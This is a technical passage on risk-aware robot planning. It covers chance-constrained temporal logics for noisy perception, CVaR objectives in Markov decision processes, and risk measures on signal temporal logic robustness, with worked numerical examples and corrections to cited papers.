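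A straight wall, or one side of an obstacle, divides the plane in two. A position x is on the free side if a·x + b ≤ 0, where the coefficients a and b describe the line. The perception software supplies a Gaussian distribution for these coefficients, and the basic C2TL statement is

Pr(a·x + b ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Formulas combine such statements with "and", "or", "not" and a time-limited "until", from which "always" and "eventually" follow. A typical requirement is

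□ [Pr(outside all obstacles) ≥ 1 − δ₁] ∧ ◊ [Pr(at the destination) ≥ 1 − δ₂]

with a deadline on "eventually". The temporal operators have no probabilities of their own. Jha and colleagues reason that the order and deadlines of a mission are usually certain, and that a sensor reading concerns only one moment. This makes planning much easier, but it means that the formula limits the risk at each moment and leaves open how the risks add up over a run.

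The logic has two forms of negation. Let φ be the statement that the vehicle is clear of the wall with probability at least 99%. The logical negation ¬φ means that this probability is below 99%. The probabilistic negation ∼φ means that the probability of the vehicle not being clear is at least 99%. If the vehicle has a 60% probability of being clear, ¬φ holds but φ and ∼φ do not.

Jha and colleagues prove that ∼φ implies ¬φ whenever δ is below 0.5. If the vehicle fails to be clear with probability at least 1 − δ, it is clear with probability at most δ, which is less than 1 − δ. When δ is above 0.5, ¬φ implies ∼φ, and φ and ∼φ can both be true. With δ = 0.8, for example, each requires a probability of only 0.2. The positions that satisfy ¬φ generally do not form a convex set, so ¬φ is hard to impose directly. When δ is below 0.5, a planner can instead impose ∼φ, which has the same convenient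 form as φ and ensures ¬φ.

### From a probability to a margin

To simplify the notation, append a constant 1 to x so that a includes b. If a has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then a·x is Gaussian with mean μ·x and standard deviation ‖Σ^½ x‖, the length of the vector Σ^½ x. Hence

Pr(a·x ≤ 0) = Φ(−μ·x / ‖Σ^½ x‖)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is at least 1 − ε exactly when

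μ·x + z · ‖Σ^½ x‖ ≤ 0, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

The result is an ordinary inequality, which keeps the vehicle at least z standard deviations from the estimated wall. Inequalities that bound the length of a vector by a linear expression are second-order cone constraints. For ε up to 0.5, z is not negative and the permitted positions form a convex set, which standard solvers handle quickly. (Jha and colleagues write the formula with a function they call "ErfInv". It has to be the normal quantile Φ⁻¹, because the inverse error function itself would put the margin on the wrong side of the wall.)

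Suppose the sensors locate a wall with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. To avoid the wall with 99% probability, z is 2.326 and the vehicle has to stay 0.47 m from the wall's estimated position. For 99.9%, z is 3.090 and the margin is 0.62 m. Reducing the risk to one in a million requires a margin of only 0.95 m, because a Gaussian distribution has thin tails. If the wall's direction is also uncertain, the margin grows with distance. With a standard deviation of 1 cm per metre in the slope, the wall's position 20 m ahead has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 m, and the margin at 99% is 0.66 m.

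### Going round an obstacle

A vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side but cannot drive through it, so the free positions do not form a convex set. The planner gives each edge i of the obstacle a variable sᵢ that is 0 or 1, and replaces the edge's constraint by

aᵢ·x + bᵢ − M·sᵢ ≤ 0

where M is a very large number. If sᵢ is 0, the vehicle has to be on the free side of that edge. If sᵢ is 1, the constraint has no effect. At least one sᵢ per obstacle must be 0. More 0/1 variables record whether each part of the formula holds at each time step: "and" takes the minimum of its parts, "or" takes the maximum, and "until" combines the two.

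The chance constraint covers all the obstacles together, and this joint probability has no simple formula. Jha and colleagues split the constraint using Boole's inequality (the union bound), by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. Each of the N edges gets a permitted risk of δ/N and its own cone constraint. If the vehicle's dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the result is a mixed-integer second-order cone program. Every plan that solves this program satisfies the original formula.

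The converse is false, so the planner rejects some acceptable plans. One reason is that the union bound overstates the total risk when two or more of the events can happen together. (Jha and colleagues mistakenly call it exact for independent events.) Another is that the equal split assigns risk to edges that don't matter. For a single square obstacle and δ = 1%, each edge gets 0.25%, which raises the margin from 0.47 to 0.56 m even though the vehicle relies on only one edge.

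Corners cause a third loss, which the paper overlooks because it treats the step with the variables sᵢ as an exact equivalence. Suppose the vehicle has a 90% probability of being beyond each of two adjacent edges of an obstacle, with independent errors. It is then outside the obstacle with probability 99%. The planner has to commit to one edge, which gives only 90%, so it rejects the position.

### Moving risk to where it is useful

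A vehicle that stays far away from most obstacles uses almost none of the risk assigned to them. Jha and colleagues therefore start from the plan for equal shares and redistribute the risk:

1. Find the constraints that limit the plan, such as a wall the vehicle is skirting.
2. For each of the other constraints, compute the actual probability of violation and lower the permitted risk halfway towards it.
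3. Divide the freed risk equally among the limiting constraints.
4. Plan again, and stop when the cost improves by less than 1%.

The old plan remains permissible in every round, so the cost never rises, and the total permitted risk stays the same. (The printed pseudocode gives the freed risk the wrong sign, which would tighten the limiting constraints as well.)

If 20 constraints share a risk of 1% equally and only one wall limits the plan, the vehicle initially stays 0.66 m from the wall. If the other 19 violations are practically impossible, the first round raises the wall's share of the risk from 0.05% to 0.525% and reduces the margin to 0.51 m. Further rounds bring it close to 0.47 m. In a test on a map with a total risk of 1%, the method shortened the path by 6% in four rounds, which took 119 seconds. The method keeps the values of sᵢ from the first plan, so it cannot find a shorter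 route on the other side of an obstacle.

### The simulated drives

Jha and colleagues tested the planner on problems from earlier papers. In one, a vehicle crosses a map with uncertain walls and an obstacle in the middle. The planner chose the long way round, because the short way would have broken the chance constraint. It took 4.1 seconds, compared with 25.2 for an earlier method. In another, a car overtakes a tractor-trailer that may move into its lane. If the trailer does so while the two are side by side, the car can't prevent an accident, so the best it can do is to pass quickly. Planning took 5.8 seconds. The researchers then estimated by simulation how often the plans failed:

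| Problem | Permitted violations | Violations in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain map | 0.1% | None in 10,000 runs |
| Uncertain map | 1% | 0.08% |
| Overtaking | 1.5% | 0.04% |

The plans were more than ten times safer than the 1% and 1.5% limits required, so the approximations left unused much of the permitted risk, which the vehicle could have used to take more efficient routes. The wall positions in the map simulations came from the same Gaussian distributions that the planner had assumed. The tests therefore support the calculation but provide no evidence that real sensor errors follow those distributions.

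In a third problem, an obstacle blocks the car's lane and the car has to use the oncoming lane. With a permitted collision probability of 0.01%, the car sped up and returned to its lane before the oncoming vehicle arrived. When the estimate of that vehicle's speed was made ten times less certain, the car waited for the vehicle to pass. A planner based on random sampling produced an unsafe plan in about the same time, 4 seconds. Sampling needs more runs as the permitted probability shrinks, but C2TL's planning time hardly changes because the probability only affects the constant z.

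### Updating the constraints on the way

Sadigh and Kapoor independently developed almost the same logic as C2TL, called probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2016). Sadigh later co-wrote the 2018 paper on C2TL. Yoo and Belta use the name PrSTL for a different logic in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015). Sadigh and Kapoor's PrSTL also puts probabilities in the basic statements and turns them into cone constraints. It uses one 0/1 variable for each formula and another for its probabilistic negation, and both can be 0 if the vehicle is too unsure of either. Jha and colleagues need only one variable per formula. They describe PrSTL as having no restriction on the probabilities, although Sadigh and Kapoor also limit the permitted risk to 0.5. Formulas built only with "and" and "always"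 need no 0/1 variables, which makes the planning problem convex.

The more important difference in practice is that the distributions change during the run. The vehicle plans 20 steps ahead, carries out the first step, updates its estimate of the obstacles from new sensor data and plans again. In one simulation, a quadrotor had to stay below a ceiling with probability 95% while learning where the ceiling was. Its first plan met this requirement under its initial estimate, but the estimate was wrong and the plan led through the ceiling. The updates corrected the plan before the quadrotor got there.

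### From one step to the whole run

The formula □ [Pr(clear) ≥ 0.99] allows a 1% risk at every step. Over 20 steps, the union bound therefore allows a total risk of up to 20%. If the errors are independent and the vehicle uses its full allowance each time, the risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%. For other limits, with the margin from a wall whose position has a standard deviation of 0.2 m:

| Permitted risk per step | Margin | Union bound over 20 steps | Independent errors |
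|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.66 m | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.47 m | 20% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 0.33 m | 100% | 64.2% |
| 20% | 0.17 m | No useful bound | 98.8% |

Sadigh and Kapoor use 5% for the quadrotor and 20% for a car that turns right across the path of another vehicle. A vehicle reaches the totals in the table only if it stays at its limit throughout, which the formulas allow.

Correlated errors can make the total risk much smaller. If a vehicle measures a wall once and drives parallel to it, it is either too close at every step or at none, so the risk for the whole run is still 1%. The map simulations were similar because each drew the wall positions once and kept them for the entire path. A C2TL formula doesn't distinguish between these cases. The 2018 paper is also unclear about what δ covers. Its encoding splits δ among the constraints at one time step, but its method for redistributing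 risk appears to split it over the whole run. On the second reading, the union bound covers the whole run for an "always" requirement but requires the wider margins in the first row of the table.

For "eventually", a probability threshold on each step can be too strict. Suppose a vehicle tries to make radio contact at each of 20 steps and succeeds with probability 0.3 each time, independently. It makes contact at least once with probability 99.9%. Yet ◊ [Pr(contact) ≥ 0.99] is false, because no single attempt is 99% likely to succeed.

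### Bounding the whole formula

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) avoids both problems by placing the probability outside the temporal operators, as in Pr(□ clear) ≥ 0.99. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) explains that probabilities in PCTL apply to whole executions of a Markov chain or MDP, while probabilities in the basic statements apply to a signal's value at a given time. For the robot at the junction, a 0.5% limit on the whole run rules out retrying the ledge until it gets across, but the same limit on each attempt permits it.

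Whole-run bounds are also possible for continuous systems. Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues (2019), in *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control With Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, bound the probability of satisfying an entire STL formula and test the method on a heating and ventilation system. The disturbances can have any distribution, as long as the planner knows their limits and a range for their mean. The union bound fails in continuous time because a run contains infinitely many moments. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead compute a tube around the planned path that contains the entire actual path with a probability of, for example, 99.99%. They enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goals by the width of the tube. If the planned path satisfies this stricter formula, the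 actual path satisfies the original one with at least the same probability. A four-legged robot completed its task in all 50 trials, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The method covers noise in the robot's motion, and the planner knows where the obstacles are.

A bound on the probability of failure over the whole run is useless if failure is certain in the long run. Ehlers, Moarref and Topcu (2016), in *Risk-Averse ω-regular Markov Decision Process Control*, consider a robot that has to patrol a walled area forever and whose turns fail with probability 0.2. It will eventually hit a wall under any policy, so every policy satisfies the requirement with probability 0 and maximising that probability gives no reason to prefer one over another. Their method instead maximises the probability of reaching each goal from the previous one, so the robot avoids unnecessary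 risks even though it cannot avoid all of them.

A whole-run constraint can also make it optimal to fail on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. One costs nothing and always fails, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, an agent that minimises mean cost chooses each action half the time. In the paper's simulation, a delivery robot that had to succeed 60% of the time sometimes gave up to save energy. Counting only the cost of successful runs removed this incentive, and the mean cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

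### Better sensing and other kinds of error

C2TL treats the accuracy of perception as given, but a vehicle can often see better from somewhere else. Halving the standard deviation of the wall's position halves the margin, which may justify a detour. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a common approach is to plan over beliefs, which are probability distributions over the robot's possible states. Han, Verhagen and colleagues do this in *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) for Gaussian beliefs and sensors whose accuracy depends on position. They describe a belief by the inverse of its covariance matrix, which makes both the chance constraints and a relaxed version of the belief updates convex. They prove that the relaxation leaves the best plan unchanged.

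In one simulation, the gap between two obstacles was too narrow for the robot's initial uncertainty, so the robot first went to a well-lit area to locate itself and then drove through. The new method found a valid plan in 2.1 seconds and the best plan in 83 seconds. A gradient-based planner took 170 seconds and found a plan with a smaller safety margin. On a second task, the gradient-based planner found no valid plan, while the new method found one in 5.6 seconds. Han and colleagues assume that every future measurement will equal its predicted value, so the plan accounts for how much a measurement reduces the uncertainty but not for the chance that it shows the robot is somewhere unexpected.

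All these margins depend on Gaussian tails. Suppose a wall detector has its usual error of 0.2 m in 98% of cases, but in the other 2% it mistakes a reflection for the wall and places the wall 2 m too far away. Fitting a single Gaussian to these errors gives a 99% margin of 0.84 m. The actual risk at that margin is 2%, twice the permitted level, and reducing it to 1% requires a margin of about 2 m. Sadigh and Kapoor suggest approximating other distributions by Gaussian ones, but that approximation would fail here.

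Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty*, model uncertainty in the environment with Gaussian mixtures, which can represent a car that may either turn or go straight. Their method allows for errors in estimating the mixture from a finite sample, and they test it on driving data. It covers obstacle avoidance but not temporal logic. They also offer a version that uses CVaR to limit the size of violations, which a chance constraint does not do.

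A planner can also assume only a mean and a variance. For the wall with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the tightest bound that holds for every such distribution requires a margin of 0.2 · √99 = 1.99 m at 99%, over four times the Gaussian figure. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) argues that such bounds are often too conservative and instead plans against a set of plausible distributions.

Calibration data can replace an assumed error distribution when perception is learned. Conformal prediction records the detector's errors in known scenes and uses a high quantile of them as a bound. With 999 recorded errors, the 990th smallest bounds the next error with probability at least 99%, if the new scene comes from the same conditions. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses such bounds, which vary with the system's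 state, to verify vehicles with learned perception.

A detector can also misidentify an object. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) plan tasks such as "first go to region 1, then go to region 2" for a robot that has only a probabilistic belief about which region is which, and replan as the robot learns more. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gets such beliefs from a vision-language model (a neural network that interprets images and text) and looks for plans that reach a goal with high probability. It does not use temporal logic, and its guarantee that the planner considers the true state depends on the model's predictions being accurate enough.

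## Conditional value-at-risk of the total return

CVaR is the mean return in the worst fraction α of runs. Unlike a chance constraint, it accounts for how hard a vehicle hits the wall. The CVaR of the whole run, like the CPT-value, satisfies no Bellman equation in the original states, but it is much easier to optimise than the CPT-value because a formula replaces the tail with a threshold.

### From a tail to a threshold

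The formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev. For returns, it reads

CVaR_α(R) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[(b − R)⁺] }

where (b − R)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of b, or zero if it doesn't. The VaR is always one of the best values of b. On the robot's ledge at 5%, that is 9. The robot ends up 109 short with probability 0.01, so the CVaR is 9 − 20 · 1.09 = −12.8, as before.

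*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) uses this formula to find the best policy. The agent maximises over both b and the policy, in either order, so it can fix b, find the policy with the smallest mean shortfall, and repeat for other values of b. Finding the policy for a fixed b is an expected-utility problem with utility −(b − x)⁺. It requires one extra state variable, which starts at b and drops by each reward the agent collects.

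Suppose a trader's first deal earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. For the second, she can take a certain 4 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. She wants the highest CVaR at the 40% level. The mean shortfalls are:

| b | After earning 0: certain 4 | After earning 0: gamble | After earning 10: certain 4 | After earning 10: gamble | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
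| 4 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 14 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 4 |

The best threshold is 10, with a value of 10 − 2.5 · (0.5 · 4) = 5. The trader should gamble if the first deal earned nothing. If it earned 10, either choice gives the same CVaR.

The search over b can have local optima. Here the value drops to 3.33 between b = 4 and b = 10, so a search that starts at 4 and accepts only improvements stays there. Bäuerle and Ott point out this lack of convexity, but they bound the slope, so searching a fine enough grid finds the best threshold. Each grid point requires solving one MDP.

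They apply the method to a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, winning each with probability 0.8. Before each game she can stake any whole number of units she has. Simulating each policy 100,000 times gave these averages for the worst outcomes:

| Fraction of worst runs | Policy optimised for that fraction | Staking everything each time | Never betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.7% | 36.91 | 36.91 | 5 |
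| 50.8% | 12.31 | 0 | 5 |
| 18.6% | 6.50 | 0 | 5 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Staking everything gives the highest mean, but it leaves the gambler with nothing about two thirds of the time. At the 2.5% CVaR level, the best policy is not to play, even though every game is strongly in her favour.

### Changing the plan halfway

The trader plans to gamble if her first deal earns nothing. When that happens and she recalculates the CVaR at 40% for the second deal alone, the gamble scores 0 and the certain payment scores 4, so she switches. This is an example of time inconsistency, in which a plan that was best at the start is no longer best by the same criterion later, although nothing unforeseen has happened. If she foresees the switch and can't prevent it, the CVaR of the two deals together is 4 instead of 5.

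The conflict arises because the worst 40% of runs all begin with a failed first deal, and they make up 80% of the runs that begin that way. Under the original plan, the trader therefore judges the second deal by its CVaR at 80%, which is 5 for the gamble. If she recalculates at 40%, she applies a stricter standard. Bäuerle and Ott suggest that the decision-maker fix b instead of α. With b = 10 and nothing earned so far, the gamble still has the smaller mean shortfall, so the trader has no reason to change her mind.

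CVaR also lets the agent waste money in good runs. In an example from the same paper, an agent has an even chance of landing in a state that will cost it 1. If it avoids that state, it can pay 0.5 for nothing without changing the CVaR at 50%, which depends only on the worst half of runs, and those runs cost 1. Choosing the policy with the highest mean return among those with the best CVaR would prevent this.

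A step-by-step objective avoids the inconsistency. Under it, the trader would always take the certain 4, for a value of 4. Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) solves problems with this kind of objective by value iteration.

The drawback of applying CVaR step by step is that its caution compounds, as the distortion does in step-by-step CPT. Suppose each of ten steps independently costs 10 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. The CVaR at 5% of the total cost is 22.5. The step-by-step version gives 100, the cost of a run in which all ten steps go wrong, which has a probability of about one in ten trillion.

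### The shortcut that failed

The accumulated reward can take a huge number of values, which makes the extra state variable expensive. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed tracking the risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. They started from a result by Pflug and Pichler for a fixed policy. If the next state is s with probability p_s, then, leaving out the immediate reward,

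CVaR_α(R) = min over ζ of Σ ζ_s · CVaR of R from s, at level α · ζ_s / p_s

The weights ζ_s add up to 1, and none may exceed p_s/α. We can picture an adversary choosing them to make the result as bad as possible. In the trader's case, the adversary puts all the weight on the failed first deal, which raises the level there from 40% to 80%.

To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent choose the best action for each state and risk level inside this formula. The result looks like a Bellman equation, and they solved it by value iteration, interpolating between a limited number of risk levels. They claimed that this method gave the best policy for every starting level in a single computation, with a bound on the error. Several later algorithms and at least one application, in motion planning for automated vehicles, relied on this claim.

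Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the claim is false. In their counterexample, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a return of 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. If the agent chooses the certain 0, the worst half of runs all return 0, so the CVaR at 50% is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so the CVaR is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method of Chow and colleagues gives 4.

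Let ζ be the weight on state 1. In this example it is also the risk level there. The agent's two options are worth

certain 0: 10 − 10ζ

gamble: max{ 10 − 60ζ, 90ζ − 50 }

If the agent commits to the certain 0, the adversary answers with ζ = 1 and the value is 0. If it commits to the gamble, the adversary answers with ζ = 0.4 and the value is −14. The faulty equation lets the agent choose after seeing ζ. At ζ = 1 the agent would gamble and get 40, and at ζ = 0.4 it would take the certain 0 and get 6. The adversary's best choice is then ζ = 0.6, where both options are worth 4. A real agent never sees ζ, which exists only in the calculation. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the error is in the equation.

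The error can also lead to a bad policy. In a second example, with three actions, the method reports a CVaR of 100 and picks a policy whose actual CVaR is 0, although another action would give 50. Increasing one of the rewards can make this loss arbitrarily large.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the error to inconsistent risk levels. In the three-action example, the computed policy takes the second action in state 1 because the calculation sets the risk level there at 50%. But all the runs through state 1 belong to the worst half, so the level should be 100%, and at that level the policy prescribes the first action. No assignment of risk levels is consistent with the policy's behaviour.

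They also prove that no algorithm can produce the promised policy for all starting levels. In the same example, starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to a level of 50% in state 1, but each requires a different action there. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest, as the threshold method already does.

Pflug and Pichler's formula remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the risk level. Hau and colleagues prove that a similar split does find the best policy for VaR. The VaR formula maximises over the split, whereas the CVaR formula minimises, and the order of two maximisations doesn't affect the result.

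Another idea from the 2015 paper survives with a small repair. The CVaR at level α is the mean return under the worst model in which no run is more than 1/α times as likely as in the original. On the ledge at 5%, this worst model raises the probability of a fall from 1% to 20%, and the mean becomes 0.2 · (−100) + 0.8 · 9 = −12.8. CVaR thus insures against underestimating a danger by up to a known factor, though not against a danger that the model leaves out altogether. (Chow and colleagues let the changes to the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and time. For the two figures to agree in general, the changes must also be able to depend on the history.)

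### What verification can compute

*Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that computes the best CVaR exactly when the only reward comes at the end of the run. The algorithm guesses the VaR, which must be one of the possible outcomes, and solves a linear program that marks off the worst fraction of the probability. In the same setting, the algorithm of Brihaye and colleagues for the CPT-value takes time exponential in the number of outcomes.

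The problem is easy because the threshold formula reduces it to k ordinary MDPs, where k is the number of outcomes. For each outcome b, one replaces every final reward r by −(b − r)⁺ and solves the resulting MDP. The agent therefore needs neither memory nor randomness. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove the same for long-run average rewards.

Randomization becomes necessary when the requirements also include a minimum mean. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 5, and another gives 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. The policy must have a mean of at least 6 and a CVaR at 5% of at least 2. The certain action fails the first requirement and the risky one fails the second, but choosing the certain action with probability 3/4 gives a mean of 6 and a CVaR of 2.5. For long-run averages, the agent may also have to remember the outcome of its random choice. All of these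 single-reward problems can still be solved in polynomial time.

Choosing between two actions at random never gives a higher CVaR than the better action, and it can give a lower CVaR than either. At the 20% level, the two actions each have a CVaR of 5, while a fair coin toss between them has a CVaR of 3.75. A set of CVaR constraints can therefore force the agent to choose a single action instead of randomizing. This is why the problem becomes NP-hard with several kinds of reward, each with its own constraint.

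Costs that accumulate along the way are harder. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, considers an agent that must reach a goal and wants the lowest CVaR of the total cost, with no time limit and no discounting. If each step costs 1 and the VaR is n steps, then

CVaR_α = n + (1/α) · (mean number of further steps after step n)

where runs that have already reached the goal count as zero. This is the threshold formula again, written for costs. Take a process that ends with probability 0.5 at each step. At the 5% level, n is 5. By then 3.125% of runs are still going, with two more steps to come on average, so the CVaR is 5 + 0.0625/0.05 = 6.25. (The paper's rule for finding n gives 4 here, which contradicts its own definition of VaR.)

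Once a run's cost has passed the VaR, the agent should minimise the mean remaining cost. Before that point, its best action can depend on how many steps it has taken, and Meggendorfer constructs models in which the agent has to count up to an exponentially large number of steps. Minimising the VaR first and only then optimising the remaining runs can make the tail arbitrarily long.

Meggendorfer gives two algorithms with guaranteed results, one using linear programming and the other value iteration. Both take exponential time in the worst case, though a prototype handled several models of moderate size. He conjectures, but does not prove, that the agent never needs to randomise. The conjecture follows from the threshold formula, because for a fixed b the problem becomes an ordinary one once the running cost is stored in the state, and such problems have deterministic optimal policies.

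### Learning from rare runs

An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate the tail from the few runs that fall in it. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) describes a typical update for costs. In the equivalent update for returns, the agent keeps a running estimate of the VaR and lowers the probability of the actions in each run whose return falls below it, in proportion to the shortfall. The other runs, about 95 in every 100 at the 5% level, contribute nothing to the CVaR part of the update.

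On the robot's ledge, estimating the mean return with a standard error of 2 takes about 29 runs. Estimating the CVaR at 5% with the same standard error takes about 11,800, 400 times as many, because the formula multiplies the mean shortfall, and therefore its error, by 20. Small batches can also be misleading. No fall occurs in 37% of 100-run batches, and the estimated CVaR in those batches is 9, better than the corridor's 7. With the threshold at 9, every run in such a batch has a shortfall of zero, so the policy gradient is also zero and the agent learns nothing about the danger.

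Recent work treats CVaR as one of a family of objectives, the optimized certainty equivalents:

OCE(R) = max over b of { b + E[u(R − b)] }

Here u is a concave utility function. With u(x) = x, the formula gives the mean. With u(x) = x/α for negative x and 0 otherwise, it gives CVaR. An exponential u gives the entropic risk measure, which ranks policies the same way as expected exponential utility.

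*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) extends Bäuerle and Ott's construction to all optimized certainty equivalents. The agent starts with a budget b, subtracts each reward from it, and treats the remaining budget as part of the state. With the right initial budget, the best risk-neutral policy in this enlarged MDP is optimal for the original objective, so learning algorithms for mean returns can be used to find it. The agent knows exactly how the budget changes, so adding it leaves nothing more to learn about the environment. However, it does not make bad runs more frequent in the data.

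*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) studies how much data an agent needs in a discounted MDP when the risk measure is applied at each step. This version depends on the tail at each transition, so rare events remain a difficulty, but the agent needs no budget variable.

### CVaR as a special case of prospect theory

CVaR is a CPT-value with linear utility, no loss aversion and the weighting functions

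w⁺(p) = max{ 0, (p − (1 − α)) / α }

w⁻(p) = min{ p/α, 1 }

To see this, keep only the worst fraction α of runs and scale their probabilities up so that they add up to 1. Among these runs, the probability of a return of at most x is

min{ P(R ≤ x)/α, 1 } = w⁻(P(R ≤ x))

The probability of a return above x is 1 minus this. Since P(R ≤ x) = 1 − P(R > x), it equals

max{ 0, (P(R > x) − (1 − α)) / α } = w⁺(P(R > x))

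The mean of any distribution is the integral of P(R > z) over positive z, minus the integral of P(R < −z) over positive z. Replacing these two probabilities with their weighted versions gives the mean of the worst fraction α, which is the CVaR. The resulting expression is the CPT integral with these weighting functions. For the ledge at α = 5%, w⁺(0.99) = 0.8 and w⁻(0.01) = 0.2, so the CVaR is 0.8 · 9 − 0.2 · 100 = −12.8.

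The two functions satisfy w⁺(p) = 1 − w⁻(1 − p), the condition for a distortion risk measure. With linear utility, this means that adding 5 to every return adds 5 to the CVaR, so the reference point does not affect any decision. Under CVaR, the bettor's choice would not depend on whether the price of the coupon counted as a loss. The slopes of the two functions never exceed 1/α, so the results that fail for the standard CPT curves because of their infinite slope hold for CVaR.

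For gains, w⁺ is zero up to p = 1 − α, so outcomes that occur only in the best runs have no effect on the CVaR. The standard curves give extra weight to the best outcomes as well as the worst. If one run in a hundred on the ledge earned the robot an extra 1,000 points, the CVaR at 5% would still be −12.8, and a robot maximizing it would stay in the corridor. The CPT-value would rise from 1.17 to about 25, above the corridor's 5.54, so a robot maximizing that would take the ledge.

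## Tail risk of violating a temporal-logic specification

CVaR averages numbers, such as returns, but a run either satisfies a temporal-logic formula or violates it. The chance-constrained logics for noisy perception therefore limit only the probability of a violation. Signal temporal logic (STL) also gives each run a number, called robustness, that measures how clearly the run satisfies or violates the formula. VaR and CVaR apply to robustness values as they do to returns.

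### The robustness of a run

The robustness of a basic statement is the distance to the boundary of the region where it holds, with a minus sign if the statement is false. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.20 m from a ledge and eventually come within 0.50 m of a desk. In a run of four steps, the margins in metres are:

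| Step | Distance from ledge | Ledge margin | Distance to desk | Desk margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 1.9 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The "always" part has robustness 0.06 and the "eventually" part 0.2, so the whole formula has robustness 0.06. The run would still satisfy the formula if every position shifted by up to 6 cm. If the robot had been only 0.15 m from the ledge at step 3, the robustness would have been −0.05.

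Robustness can underestimate the true tolerance, which is how far a signal can change before it violates the specification. For example, the formula "x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 0" has robustness 0.5 at x = 0.5, although no value of x violates it. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that robustness never overestimates the tolerance, so a risk computed from robustness is never too low.

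### Equally frequent violations

In a stochastic system, robustness varies from run to run. Consider two controllers that must keep a robot at least 0.20 m from the ledge. Each succeeds with 0.10 m to spare in 96% of runs and fails in the other 4%:

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness when it fails | −0.02 | −0.50 |
| Probability of violation | 4% | 4% |
| VaR at 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
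| CVaR at 5% | 0.004 | −0.38 |

Controller A sometimes comes within 18 cm of the ledge, while controller B sometimes ends up 30 cm beyond it. Both meet a chance constraint that permits violations in 5% of runs, and changing the permitted percentage would not separate them. CVaR separates them because it accounts for the size of the violations. For B, CVaR is (0.04 · (−0.50) + 0.01 · 0.10) / 0.05 = −0.38. Requiring a CVaR of at least zero also guarantees that the chance constraint is met, since CVaR never exceeds VaR.

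### A risk measure on each predicate

One option is to put the risk measure inside the formula. In *Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Systems under Risk Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas define risk signal temporal logic (RiSTL), whose basic statements limit the VaR, CVaR or mean of a predicate's shortfall. The positions of obstacles and goals are random, and the controller knows their distribution. The temporal operators are unchanged, so RiSTL can require the risk of hitting an obstacle to be low at every moment, but it can't limit the risk of ever hitting it.

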